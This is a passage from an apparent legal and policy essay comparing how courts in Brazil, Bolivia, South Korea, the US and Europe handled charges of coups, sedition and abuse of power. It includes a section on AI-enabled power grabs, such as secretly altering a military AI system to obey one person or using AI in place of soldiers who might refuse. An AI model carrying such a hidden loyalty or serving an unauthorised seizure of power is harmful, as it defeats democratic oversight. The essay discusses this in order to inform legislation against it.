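The law worked less well for the crowd. The Supreme Court convicted hundreds of people over the riot. It sentenced one woman, who had written on a statue with lipstick, to 14 years for several offences, including both of those in the table. The exclusion clause did not help the defendants because the court did not regard storming the buildings as protest. So a violence requirement can prevent the prosecution of peaceful people and still let minor participants receive the penalties meant for leaders.

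Brazil's Congress enacted a law in May 2026 that changes how judges calculate sentences for these two crimes. A majority of the Supreme Court had voted to uphold it by 6 December, according to *Majority of Brazil's top court backs law* (The Straits Times, 2026). The court's online vote runs until 15 December (Silva, *Brazil Court Tests Law Cutting Coup Terms*, 2026).

Upholding the law may not shorten Bolsonaro's sentence, which he is serving under house arrest. Moraes argued in his vote that judges should still add the penalties for the two crimes when a defendant committed them through separate acts, as the court found Bolsonaro had. The law also allows a reduction of up to two thirds for crimes committed in a crowd, but not for leaders or financiers. Moraes added that any amnesty or pardon for crimes against democracy would be unconstitutional (Anjos, 2026, *Moraes vota pela validade da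 Lei da Dosimetria, mas impõe limites*).

### Bolivia tries an interim president

Bolivia's president, Evo Morales, resigned in November 2019 after a disputed election, mass protests and a police mutiny, and after the army's commander publicly suggested that he go. The officials next in line had also resigned. Jeanine Áñez, an opposition senator, declared herself interim president in a session that lacked a quorum because Morales's party stayed away. The constitutional court endorsed the succession in a statement the same day.

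Each side then accused the other of attacking the state. Áñez's government accused Morales of sedition and terrorism. After his party won the 2020 election, prosecutors had Áñez arrested in March 2021. A court sentenced her to ten years in prison in June 2022. Officials called the case "Coup d'État II", but the court convicted her of breach of duty and making "resolutions contrary to the Constitution and the laws".

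The second offence has much the same weakness as Armenia's article. An official can make an unconstitutional decision in good faith, and courts regularly annul such decisions. The case against Áñez depended mainly on who was entitled to succeed Morales, and the constitutional court had initially supported her claim. The verdict did not cover the gravest events of her presidency. Security forces killed about 20 people in Sacaba and Senkata in her first days in office, and she had signed a decree shielding soldiers from criminal liability.

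Bolivia's Supreme Court annulled the sentence on 5 November 2025. It ruled that an ordinary court should not have tried her, because the constitution provides a special procedure for presidents. She left prison the next day, after more than four and a half years in custody. The legal argument was strong and had been available from the beginning, but the court accepted it only after Morales's old party had lost the national elections, and three days before a new president took office. Both the conviction and the annulment followed changes of power, so it is hard to treat either as good evidence of independent review.

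### "Anti-state forces" in South Korea

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law, saying he had to eradicate "anti-state forces" that sympathised with North Korea. The country's National Security Act has long punished membership of "anti-state" organisations, so the accusation was familiar. Yoon directed it at the opposition, which held a majority in the National Assembly and had been blocking his legislation and impeaching his officials.

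A martial law decree banned all political activity, and soldiers and police tried to seal off the assembly. Enough members got inside to vote martial law down, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it. Yoon, the incumbent, had used a legal category of illegitimate power to justify a power grab. His complaint that a hostile majority was paralysing the government resembled the prosecution's theory in Hong Kong.

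In January 2025, before his opponents had won the presidency, Yoon became the first sitting South Korean president to be arrested and indicted. The Constitutional Court removed him that April. In February 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection.

According to Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026), to establish insurrection the prosecution had to prove both a riot, meaning force sufficient to disturb the peace of a region, and an intent to subvert the constitution. The law defines that intent as aiming to use force to overthrow constitutional bodies or make it impossible for them to function.

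The judges refused to treat an unlawful declaration of martial law as an insurrection in itself, because a president facing a real emergency might then hesitate to command the army. They relied instead on Yoon having sent armed men to keep legislators out of their building and arrest leading politicians. The court did not need to decide whether the opposition had used its majority responsibly, and it acknowledged that the constitution offers too few ways to break a deadlock.

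Yoon told the court that he had wanted to warn the nation about the assembly's "anti-state" conduct. The judges counted this against him, as evidence that he meant to stop the assembly from working.

Nobody died when South Korean President Yoon imposed martial law, according to Michigan Public's *Former South Korean President Yoon receives life sentence for imposing martial law* (2026), so his action would not have met the casualty threshold in California's or New York's AI law.

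The Supreme Court drew a further distinction in November 2026, between what Yoon's prime minister, Han Duck-soo, did before and after martial law took effect. A lower court had sentenced him to 15 years for his part in the insurrection. Xinhua's *S. Korea's top court overturns ruling, orders retrial* (2026) reports that the judges agreed Han took part once martial law was in force, when he pressed ministers to sign the decree and discussed blockading institutions and cutting power to media outlets. But they did not accept that he was guilty for suggesting a cabinet meeting and helping to summon ministers beforehand, and they sent the case back to the Seoul High Court. An official might propose a meeting either to help a coup or to slow one down.

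Yoon faces several other cases:

- In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence for crimes connected with the martial law attempt and its aftermath, according to Kapoor (2026) in *South Korea top court upholds Yoon's 7-year sentence*.
- In September an appeal court acquitted him of perjury, as The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon acquitted of perjury in appellate trial* (2026) reports.
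- On 4 December another appeal court reduced his sentence from 30 to 23 years for sending drones over Pyongyang. Prosecutors said he had wanted to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026).

The insurrection case is still under appeal. Prosecutors have again asked for the death penalty, and the Seoul High Court will rule on 26 January 2027, according to 홍 and 이 (2026) in *사형 구형받은 尹 "내란 아냐" 항변…내년 1월 26일 선고(종합)*.

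Yoon's supporters say the verdict was political, and the leader of his party accuses the current government of controlling the judiciary. They can point out that Lee Jae-myung, who became president in June 2025, chose the special counsel who took over the case, and that Lee was among the politicians soldiers had orders to arrest. But the courts have denied the special counsel some of what he sought, acquitting Yoon on one charge, reducing sentences and partly rejecting the case against Yoon's prime minister.

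### What made some cases stronger

South Korea had the strongest case of the four. Prosecutors could show that soldiers went to the assembly, whatever anyone thought of Yoon or the opposition. Brazil had similar evidence, but the link between Bolsonaro and the violence was less direct and the choice of judges was much worse. In Armenia and Bolivia, the charge required a court to decide whether someone had eliminated a principle or made an unconstitutional decision, which people from rival parties can disagree about even when they agree on every fact.

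This supports the second premise of the argument from abuse, that it is harder to judge whether power is illegitimate than to count deaths. If a crime requires violence, the court must establish that violence occurred before it reaches the political question of legitimacy. The US Constitution similarly limits treason to levying war against the United States or aiding its enemies.

The cases also differed in what prosecutors chose to charge. Kocharyan's case involved soldiers and deaths, so prosecutors might have had a reasonable case under a better law. They weakened their case by choosing an offence that did not exist in 2008 and did not require proof of violence. Bolivia's prosecutors also had killings to investigate, but the verdict against Áñez concerned how she came to power.

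Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and the sample is biased because all of the defendants had lost power or were losing it. A leader whose power grab succeeds will usually control the prosecutors, whatever the law requires them to prove.

### When nobody needs to use force

Yoon needed soldiers because people were trying to enter a building. Bolsonaro needed his commanders to agree, and two of them said no. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, as in Forethought's scenarios, a future leader might need neither. A requirement of "violence or serious threat" would still cover part of such a power grab:

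| Step | Would a violence requirement cover it? |
|---|---|
| Robot soldiers surround a parliament | Probably, as a threat, even if they hurt nobody |
| A cyberattack stops the legislature from voting | Unclear, unless it endangers people |
| A company hides a loyalty to its chief executive in a military model | Probably not, until someone uses or threatens to use the weapons |
| A president replaces civil servants with AI that obeys only him | No |
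| A government uses AI to investigate every opposition donor for minor offences | No |

The third row matters most for AI developers. By the time anyone threatens force, thousands of weapons may contain the hidden loyalty and the attempt may be impossible to stop, so a criminal offence that requires violence would apply too late. The last two rows are harder to legislate for, because governments have legitimate reasons to automate offices and investigate donors, and a law broad enough to cover every abuse would also cover ordinary administration.

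Using AI in place of people could also deprive prosecutors of witnesses. In Brazil, the men who refused to join the plan later described it in court. An AI system in their place might not refuse, and unless somebody preserved its records, prosecutors might have much less evidence of what the leader had ordered.

Deleting the violence requirement without replacing it would recreate the Armenian problem. The Venice Commission's comparison suggests a better option, since states that do not require violence generally name specific acts instead. For example, a legislature could prohibit secretly altering a military AI system so that it obeys an unauthorised person. Investigators could look for evidence of this in the system and its records before anyone deployed soldiers or robots against a parliament, and they would not have to decide whether a constitutional principle still existed.

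## What narrow definitions achieved in the United States

Narrowing an offence to specific acts protects people only if prosecutors can't charge them under another law. In the United States, for example, the constitution has defined treason in two sentences since 1789, but Congress later passed much broader laws against disloyal speech.

### Two kinds of treason

Under Article III of the Constitution, treason consists only of levying war against the United States, or of adhering to its enemies and giving them aid and comfort. Because of the word "only", Congress and the courts cannot add other kinds of treason. Conviction requires testimony from two witnesses to the same overt act, meaning an outward deed, or a confession in open court.

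The men who wrote the Constitution's treason clause had reason to be careful. Nearly all of them had committed treason under British law, as the Supreme Court pointed out in *Cramer v. United States* (1945). They also knew how broadly the crime could be defined. Under Henry VIII, English treason came to include believing that the king had been lawfully married to Anne of Cleves. In 1781 New York made it a felony to maintain that the British king had any authority over the state.

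At the Constitutional Convention in August 1787, James Madison thought the proposed definition of treason was too narrow and wanted to give Congress more latitude. Five months later, he defended the definition in *Federalist 43* (1788). He wrote that "new-fangled and artificial treasons" had been the chief weapons of "violent factions". If Congress could redefine treason, whichever party controlled it could accuse its rivals of treason, which is much the same worry as the argument from abuse.

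The Convention required both witnesses to testify to the same overt act of treason, knowing that this could make some traitors harder to convict. Benjamin Franklin supported the requirement, arguing that treason prosecutions were "generally virulent" and that perjury came too easily in them. James Wilson, a delegate from Pennsylvania, saw arguments on both sides and warned that a traitor who wrote secretly to an enemy could be extremely hard to convict.

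### Drinks with a saboteur

In June 1942 Anthony Cramer, a German-born American, met his old friend Werner Thiel in New York. Thiel had just landed from a German submarine with a group of saboteurs. FBI agents who were watching later testified that the two men met, drank together and talked for a long time. The prosecution did not have two witnesses to anything the men said.

Cramer had also taken about $3,600 from Thiel for safekeeping. That looks much more like help than the meetings do, but prosecutors withdrew it from the jury because they could not prove it in the way the Constitution requires. The jury convicted Cramer based on the meetings, and the Supreme Court overturned the conviction 5–4 in 1945.

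The majority held that the act the witnesses saw must show, in its setting, that the accused actually gave the enemy aid and comfort. Prosecutors may use other evidence to prove the intention to betray, because witnesses cannot see an intention, but that evidence cannot substitute for the act itself. In Cramer's case, it included letters he wrote before the war, his refusal to buy government bonds, and a newspaper copy of the Constitution on which he had marked the treason clause.

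The lower court had treated the overt act as it would in an ordinary conspiracy case, where any step towards the goal is enough, even one that looks innocent. The Supreme Court thought this would leave almost nothing of the safeguard, because the two witnesses would then confirm only what nobody disputed. "Overt act" can therefore mean two different things, and a drafter who borrows the phrase has to specify which meaning applies.

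By 1945 the federal government had not executed anyone for treason, though judges had sometimes stretched the Constitution's treason clause. In the 1790s they treated forcible resistance to a tax as levying war, and juries convicted several rebels, whom presidents then pardoned. Later courts read the clause more narrowly. In 1851 a federal court held that forcibly resisting the Fugitive Slave Law was not levying war.

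In the cases that followed an alleged conspiracy by Aaron Burr, a former vice-president, the courts also held in 1807 that conspiring to levy war was not yet levying it. By the same reasoning, a hidden loyalty in a military AI system would probably fall outside the treason clause until somebody used it.

### "Under other names"

Rufus King, another delegate, told the Convention that the argument over treason mattered less than people supposed, because the legislature could punish by death "under other names than Treason". The court in *Cramer* agreed, and saw an advantage in Congress forbidding a specific dangerous act, such as trading with the enemy, because the trial then concerns whether the defendant did it rather than whether he is a traitor. But Congress can also create a crime with a new name and a vaguer definition than treason's.

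Congress passed the Sedition Act in July 1798, when the country was close to war with France. President John Adams's Federalist Party controlled Congress. The opposition Republicans, led by Vice-President Thomas Jefferson, were friendlier to France, and many Federalists feared they would help the French subvert the country from within. The act made it a crime to publish false statements with intent to defame the government or "to stir up sedition".

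The act had safeguards that would look respectable in a modern bill. EDSITEment's *Certain Crimes Against the United States* (2018) reproduces the sections on truth, juries and expiry:

- A defendant could offer the truth of the statement as a defence.
- The jury decided whether the law applied to the words, as well as whether the defendant had published them.
- Prosecutors had to prove a malicious intent, whereas under the older law a tendency to stir up opposition was enough.
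- The act expired on 3 March 1801.

The act was also one-sided. It covered attacks on the president and Congress but not on the vice-president, as the National Constitution Center notes, so Federalists could freely abuse Jefferson, who held that office. It expired on the last day of Adams's term, so if he lost the election, his successor could not use it against anything Federalists published after that. Prosecutors could still bring cases after the expiry over anything published before it.

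### How the safeguards failed

Matthew Lyon, a Republican congressman from Vermont, was campaigning for re-election when a grand jury indicted him. One count concerned a letter he wrote before the Sedition Act passed, in which he accused the administration of "ridiculous pomp". *The Sedition Act Trials* (Ragsdale, 2005) reports that Lyon tried to prove the accusation true by asking the presiding judge, who had dined with President Adams, whether he had seen any pomp. The judge said no, and would not say whether the president's house had more pomp and servants than the tavern in Rutland. Lyon got four months in prison and a $1,000 fine.

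Lyon's question was partly a joke, but it raised a real difficulty, because most of the indictments cited opinions. As the Republican congressman Albert Gallatin had asked, "How could the truth of opinions be proven by evidence?" At the trial of the pamphleteer James Callender, Justice Samuel Chase required each piece of evidence to address the whole alleged libel, which consisted of twenty separate passages. He refused to let the main defence witness testify, and Callender's lawyers eventually walked out.

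Juries gave defendants little protection either. Marshals appointed by the president summoned the jurors, and several defendants said the marshals had picked Federalists. Judges relied on the words "under the direction of the court" to tell juries how to read the act. At the trial of Thomas Cooper, who had criticised Adams in a handbill, Chase told the jury, as a reason to convict, that the handbill was meant to turn people against the president at the next election.

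Ragsdale counts at least 26 people prosecuted between 1798 and 1801, all opponents of the administration. They included the editor of the leading opposition newspaper and a man in New Jersey who had jeered at Adams while drunk. Older histories usually give 14 prosecutions under the Sedition Act. The historian Wendell Bird's book *Criminal Dissent* counts 51, with 126 defendants, according to The New York Review of Books. Some indictments named several people, according to FIRE, a free speech group. Bird's *New Light on the Sedition Act of 1798* (2016) also discusses Pennsylvania tax protesters, whom prosecutors charged under the act's separate ban on conspiring against government measures.

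The Jack Miller Center's *The Alien and Sedition Acts* calls the Sedition Act's truth defence and the jury's role under it a greater advance for free speech than anything the act's opponents did. That may be defensible as legal history, because later lawmakers could build on both. But they made little difference to the defendants, since none of the many who tried to prove that their statements were true succeeded.

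No court ruled on whether the act was constitutional. Voters re-elected Lyon while he was in jail, and Republican newspapers multiplied. Jefferson won the presidency and pardoned those convicted. He later suggested that a few selected prosecutions in state courts would improve the Federalist press.

### The Smith Act

The Smith Act of 1940 made it a crime to advocate or teach the overthrow of the government by force, to organise a group that did so, or to join one knowing its purpose. Unlike many of the laws in Russia and Hong Kong, it mentioned force, but prosecutors did not have to show that anyone had used force or prepared to use it.

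Prosecutors first used the Smith Act against the Socialist Workers Party, convicting 18 members, according to *The Status of Freedom of Expression Under the Smith Act*. The Communist Party supported the prosecution of its rival, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia. In 1948 prosecutors charged the Communist Party's national leaders under the same act.

The Supreme Court upheld the convictions of eleven of them in *Dennis v. United States* (1951). It adopted the appeal court's formula that judges should ask whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability" justifies the restriction on speech (quoted in the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Dennis v. United States*). But the overthrow of a government is about as grave as an evil can be, so even a remote chance of it may justify a great deal of restriction.

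The Justice Department then brought 15 more cases against 129 Communists and convicted 96, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Yates v. United States (1957)*. *Today in Civil Liberties History* gives figures of 144 people prosecuted and more than 100 convicted.

One of these cases, against 14 party leaders in California, reached the Supreme Court as *Yates v. United States* (1957). The court read the act narrowly in two ways. It held that "organize" meant founding an organisation, and since the party was re-founded in 1945, the time limit for that charge had run out before the 1951 indictment. It also held that "advocate" did not cover teaching violent revolution as an abstract doctrine. The word covered only speech that urged listeners to do something, now or later, rather than merely to believe in something.

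The judges then reviewed the evidence and found hundreds of passages of doctrinal argument but only about half a dozen incidents that might count as a call to action, most of them unconnected to the defendants. They ordered five acquittals and allowed new trials for the other nine, but the government could not meet the new standard and the remaining charges were dismissed.

The court went further in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), striking down a 1919 Ohio law that punished advocating violence as a means of political reform. Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, had been convicted under that law. The ruling set a limit that binds Congress as well as the states.

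| | What prosecutors had to show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Dennis*, 1951 | A conspiracy to advocate violent overthrow when circumstances allowed, grave enough to outweigh its improbability | 11 convictions upheld |
| *Yates*, 1957 | Advocacy that urged people to act, now or in the future | 14 convictions reversed |
| *Brandenburg*, 1969 | Advocacy directed to producing imminent lawless action, and likely to produce it | 1 conviction reversed, state law void |

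After *Yates*, prosecutors won only one more Smith Act conviction that survived appeal, against the party member Junius Scales. In *Noto v. United States* (1961), the court reversed another conviction for lack of evidence of illegal advocacy.

### Did tight drafting protect people?

The Constitution's narrow definition of treason protected defendants from conviction for that crime. Cramer's case is good evidence. A jury convicted him in wartime and four justices would have upheld the verdict, but the majority reversed it because the Constitution requires two witnesses to the same overt act.

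Justice Robert Jackson wrote that opinion. Six years later he voted to uphold the convictions in *Dennis*, where the charge was a conspiracy to advocate and no such requirement applied. Justices Hugo Black and William Douglas voted the other way in both cases, against Cramer and for the Communists. Jackson's votes are consistent with the idea that he was following the text, though one judge's votes prove little and the cases differed in other ways.

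The treason clause could not protect people from a different charge. The framers wanted to stop governments from using treason law to suppress peaceful opposition, but within eleven years Congress was using a sedition law to suppress it. A narrow definition of an AI-enabled power grab would have the same limitation if the statutes also included a broader offence.

Courts have a worse record of narrowing broad laws in time. They never narrowed the Sedition Act, and several Supreme Court justices helped to enforce it. They did not narrow the Smith Act until 17 years after Congress passed it and six years after they had upheld it. By then prosecutors had convicted around a hundred Communists. The narrower reading mostly helped people who had not yet been charged or whose appeals were still open.

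### Politics or wording?

A sceptic could say that all of this was due to political change rather than wording. An election ended the Sedition Act. The Smith Act prosecutions faded as the fear of communism did, and four of the nine justices had changed between *Dennis* and *Yates*. Black more or less predicted this in his *Dennis* dissent, when he hoped that a court "in calmer times" would restore freedom of speech.

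I think this is right about the timing, but it leaves out how the later cases failed. The times were not all that calm in 1957. President Dwight Eisenhower and FBI director J. Edgar Hoover criticized *Yates*, and members of Congress introduced bills to limit the court's jurisdiction. Prosecutors still wanted convictions but couldn't get them, because the law now required proof of a call to action and their files were full of Marxist theory.

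Congress reversed half of *Yates* in 1962. The current text of the Smith Act, published by govinfo, defines "organize" to include recruiting members and forming new units. Congress left the court's reading of "advocate" in place, and the prosecutions did not come back. The record does not show whether that reading was enough to stop them or officials had lost interest.

### Political violence in 2025

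On 25 September 2025 President Donald Trump signed a memorandum called *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence*. Two weeks earlier a gunman had killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. The memorandum cites that killing, the killing of a health insurance executive, two attempts on Trump's life in 2024, and attacks on immigration officers. It attributes the violence to organised campaigns rather than isolated individuals.

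It then lists what it calls common threads behind the violence, including "anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism, and anti-Christianity", "extremism on migration, race, and gender", and hostility to people with traditional views on family and religion. These are mostly views that the president's opponents hold, or that his supporters accuse them of holding. The memorandum does not mention Melissa Hortman, a Democratic legislator whom a gunman murdered in Minnesota that June.

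The memorandum creates no new crime, and a president could not create one alone. Federal law defines domestic terrorism fairly narrowly, as criminal acts dangerous to human life that appear intended to coerce the public or the government. But the memorandum directs counterterrorism investigators to examine the funders and staff of organisations that aid political violence, and to look for breaches of the foreign agents statute. It also directs the tax authorities to ensure that no tax-exempt group finances such violence, even indirectly.

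Under *Brandenburg*, prosecutors could not convict anyone merely for being anti-capitalist, or even for supporting revolution in the abstract. That rule limits what the government may punish, but it does much less to protect a charity from investigators who want its bank records. The charity may spend heavily on lawyers and lose donors without ever being charged, much like the Georgian groups whose inspections had not ended.

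## What courts can stop, and when they fail

A government abuses a legal power when it uses the power for an ulterior purpose, such as silencing a critic. It can do this while keeping to the words of the law. Suppose a tax office audits a newspaper because the editor embarrassed a minister, and the auditors find that the paper owes tax. The law allows the audit, but the office would not have carried it out otherwise.

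Tests for foreseeability and proportionality can miss this kind of abuse, because the tax law may be clear and collecting unpaid tax is a legitimate aim. To stop the audit, a court has to ask why officials ordered it, and officials rarely write down the real reason.

### Article 18 and mixed motives

Article 18 of the European Convention on Human Rights lets courts examine a state's purpose in restricting a right, because it bars restrictions "for any purpose other than those for which they have been prescribed". According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 18 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2026), the article prohibits the misuse of power, including politically motivated prosecutions. Applicants have to invoke it together with another right, such as liberty or free assembly, but the court can find a breach of Article 18 even when the restriction did not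 otherwise breach that right.

The court used to presume that governments acted in good faith, and few applicants could prove otherwise. It set out a new approach in *Merabishvili v. Georgia* (2017). Vano Merabishvili had been Georgia's prime minister until his party lost the 2012 election. The new authorities arrested him in 2013 on charges including abuse of office. He said guards secretly took him from his cell one night so that the chief prosecutor could question him about a former prime minister's death and a former president's bank accounts. The government denied this, but the court found his account proven, as 1TV's *Strasbourg Court releases decision over former Georgian PM Vano Merabishvili* reports.

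The authorities therefore seemed to have two purposes, investigating crimes and extracting information. For such cases the court adopted what Strasbourg Observers (2017), a blog about its case law, called an entirely new standard:

1. Did the authorities restrict a right for a purpose that the convention does not allow?
2. Did they also have a purpose that it does allow?
3. If so, which purpose was predominant? Judges consider all the circumstances, including how reprehensible the hidden purpose was and whether the balance changed over time.

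Merabishvili's detention passed this test at first, because prosecutors had a reasonable suspicion against him. It failed later, when getting information out of him became the main purpose. The court found a violation by nine votes to eight. In their *Joint Partly Dissenting Opinion*, Raimondi, Spano and colleagues thought Article 18 should apply only in the most serious cases. Merabishvili stayed in prison until 2020 because Georgian courts had convicted him in other cases.

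The test leaves incumbents some room, because a government that prosecutes a rival partly for a real crime and partly to be rid of him does not breach Article 18 if the crime was the main reason. But a stricter rule would make it harder to prosecute former ministers who do commit crimes, since prosecuting them nearly always suits their successors.

### What counted as proof

The court does not require a confession or a leaked memo, and it has accepted circumstantial evidence of several kinds.

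In *Navalnyy v. Russia* (2018), the court inferred the authorities' motive from a pattern of conduct. Police had arrested Alexei Navalny seven times in two years at public gatherings. The court focused on two of the arrests, one as he walked away from a small static protest and the other as he stood in a crowd outside a courthouse. It noted that the official reasons for the arrests had become less plausible even as the gatherings became less disorderly. It also considered the other cases against him and Russia's tightening of its protest laws, and concluded that the authorities wanted to suppress political pluralism.

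The court awarded Navalny €50,000 in damages. He survived a poisoning in 2020, and Russia jailed him when he returned in January 2021. Russia ignored the court's order to release him, and he died in prison three years later. The guide also lists a case that his Anti-Corruption Foundation brought over the suppression of pluralism, which the court decided in 2025, more than a year after his death.

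Timing mattered more in *Selahattin Demirtaş v. Turkey (No. 2)*. Demirtaş led a pro-Kurdish opposition party. Turkey's parliament lifted the immunity of many of its members in May 2016, and police arrested him that November. He was in custody during the 2017 referendum on expanding the president's powers and the 2018 presidential election, in which he ran from his cell. In September 2019 a court ordered his release, but prosecutors soon had him detained again over largely the same events under a different legal label. In 2020, after both votes, the Strasbourg court found that the predominant purpose of his detention was to stifle pluralism and told Turkey to free him immediately.

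Turkey did not free him, and in 2024 a court in Ankara sentenced him to 42 years in prison. The European Court of Human Rights ruled for him again in July 2025. By the time that judgment became final in November, he had been in prison for nine years.

In *Kavala v. Turkey* (2019), the court could compare the charges with a president's speeches. Turkey jailed Osman Kavala, a businessman who funded civil society projects, in 2017. It accused him of trying to overthrow the government through the 2013 Gezi Park protests and of involvement in the 2016 coup attempt. Much of the evidence concerned lawful activities, such as contacts with human rights groups. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan accused him in two speeches in late 2018, and about three months later prosecutors filed an indictment with similar accusations.

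A Turkish court acquitted Kavala of the Gezi charges in February 2020, but the authorities detained him again the same day. In 2022 another court sentenced him to life without parole, and the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey had failed to carry out the 2019 judgment. The Grand Chamber ruled on his case again on 25 August 2026. The Court's *Article 18* (2026), a page of case-law updates, describes his continued detention as contrary to its two previous judgments.

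These three applicants may give too bleak a picture. The Public Defender of Georgia's *Annual Human Rights Report 2018* says that states mostly respond to such judgments with measures that include releasing the applicant. Azerbaijan, for example, released the opposition politician Ilgar Mammadov, but not until 2018, four years after he won his judgment and after European governments had begun formal proceedings against it for non-compliance.

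### Four conditions for review to help

Judicial review is most likely to help people in time if the judges are independent, the accused can see the evidence, the court rules quickly, and the measure does not apply in the meantime.

Judges need protection from the government whose acts they review, because punishing one judge may intimidate others. In 2019 the Polish judge Paweł Juszczyszyn asked parliament for documents that would help him check whether another judge had been properly appointed. A disciplinary body suspended him for more than two years. In 2022 the Strasbourg court found that the suspension breached Article 18 because its predominant purpose was to punish him and deter other judges from asking the same question.

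When Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, challenged the US Defense Department's decision to list it as a "Chinese military company", the issue was access to the evidence. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled in August 2026 that Hesai should have had a chance to respond before the decision became final. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) summarises the rule. Before officials label an organisation a security risk, they must notify it, disclose the unclassified material they rely on, and let it reply in writing, unless they can show a particular need for urgency.

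A court's speed matters most before an election. The Strasbourg court's final ruling for Demirtaş came four years after his arrest, when the constitutional referendum and the presidential election were both over. The Russian organisations in *Ecodefence* waited nine years for a ruling. Armenia's Constitutional Court, by contrast, ruled soon enough for Robert Kocharyan to run for parliament.

Suspending a law while a case is pending can make up for a slow court. In 2018 Poland lowered the retirement age for Supreme Court judges from 70 to 65, which would have removed more than a third of them. That October the EU's Court of Justice ordered Poland to suspend the change until the court ruled, and the judges returned to work. The final ruling came eight months later. Without the order, the government could have filled the empty seats by then.

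### Poland's commission on Russian influence

Poland also came close to banning politicians from public posts without a trial. On 29 May 2023 the president, Andrzej Duda, signed a law that set up a commission to investigate Russian influence on Poland between 2007 and 2022. The ruling party, Law and Justice, had a serious argument for the law. Russia had invaded Ukraine, and earlier Polish governments had signed gas contracts that now looked naive.

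The lower house of parliament, where Law and Justice had a majority, would choose all nine members of the commission, and the prime minister would choose the chair. If the commission decided that someone had acted under Russian influence against Poland's interests, it could bar that person for up to ten years from posts that involve spending public money. It could also withdraw security clearances. An administrative court could check whether a decision was lawful but not re-examine the facts, and the ban would apply during the review.

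The law required a first report by 17 September, four weeks before a parliamentary election. Donald Tusk, the main opposition leader, had been prime minister for the first seven years of the period under investigation, and Poles called the law "Lex Tusk".

The Venice Commission objected to the vagueness of "Russian influence" and the discretion this gave to a body chosen by politicians, and worried about the effect on the election. The European Commission opened proceedings against Poland, the US government criticised the law, and a very large opposition march filled central Warsaw on 4 June.

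Duda had proposed amendments four days after signing, and they became law that summer. They removed the bans, excluded members of parliament from the commission and sent appeals to an ordinary court. The commission could still declare that a person could not be trusted to act properly in the public interest.

The opposition refused to nominate anyone, so candidates of the ruling party, Law and Justice, took all nine seats on the commission at the end of August. The commission published nothing before the election, which Law and Justice lost. On 29 November it recommended that Tusk and four of his former ministers should not hold posts responsible for state security. The new parliament dismissed the commission's members the same day, and Tusk became prime minister two weeks later.

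No court stopped this commission. It failed mainly because of public protest, foreign pressure and a tight timetable, and partly because of how people voted. In 2024 Tusk set up his own commission on Russian and Belarusian influence. It had no power to ban anyone, but that autumn its chairman accused a former Law and Justice defence minister of "diplomatic treason".

### A security label for an AI company

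American courts are reviewing a security label that the government applied to Anthropic, the American AI company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic had supplied US defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. Its terms barred them from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude.

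On 24 February 2026 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use emergency production powers to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company. He wrote that Anthropic's true objective was "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

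So the incumbent accused an AI company of trying to take power that did not belong to it. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a related accusation about governments that January, in an essay calling for firm limits on AI abuses within democracies to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism".

The department relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

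| | Section 3252 (2011) | Section 4713 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise "subvert" it | Similar acts, or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| While the case was pending | Court blocked the designation from 26 March | Designation stayed in force |
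| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, 25 September, by two votes to one |

Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic, gave the department's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that the company could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, that it wanted a say in operational decisions, and that it was increasingly hostile in the press. He also cited an executive who had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Anthropic replied that it could not access or change a model once the department had installed it, and that the government was retaliating against its speech.

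The California court agreed with Anthropic on most points. It read section 3252 as covering covert acts, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. It also found that the department had skipped required steps. Hegseth had to consider less intrusive measures, but the file contained only a standard sentence saying none were available. The department's rules required the intelligence under secretary to assess the risk, but Michael, who held a different post, had done it instead.

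The judge also found evidence of pretext, much of it similar to what Strasbourg accepts under Article 18:

- Hegseth announced the result before the department had written its risk memo, which is dated the next working day.
- The department first warned that Anthropic might interfere during an operation, then dropped that claim and pointed to future versions of the model.
- The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" on a contract.

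The American test for retaliation differs slightly from Strasbourg's. Once a company shows that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's action, the government must prove that it would have done the same anyway. The California court held that the government had not proved this.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under section 4713, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the opinion at length. The majority held that "manipulate" does not require a bad motive, so the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It accepted that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the department could not keep using an old version indefinitely. It also found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI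 regulation.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of surrounding words such as "sabotage" and concluded that it covered only subversive and deceptive acts. Defence lawyers in Hong Kong had made much the same argument about "other unlawful means", and they also lost.

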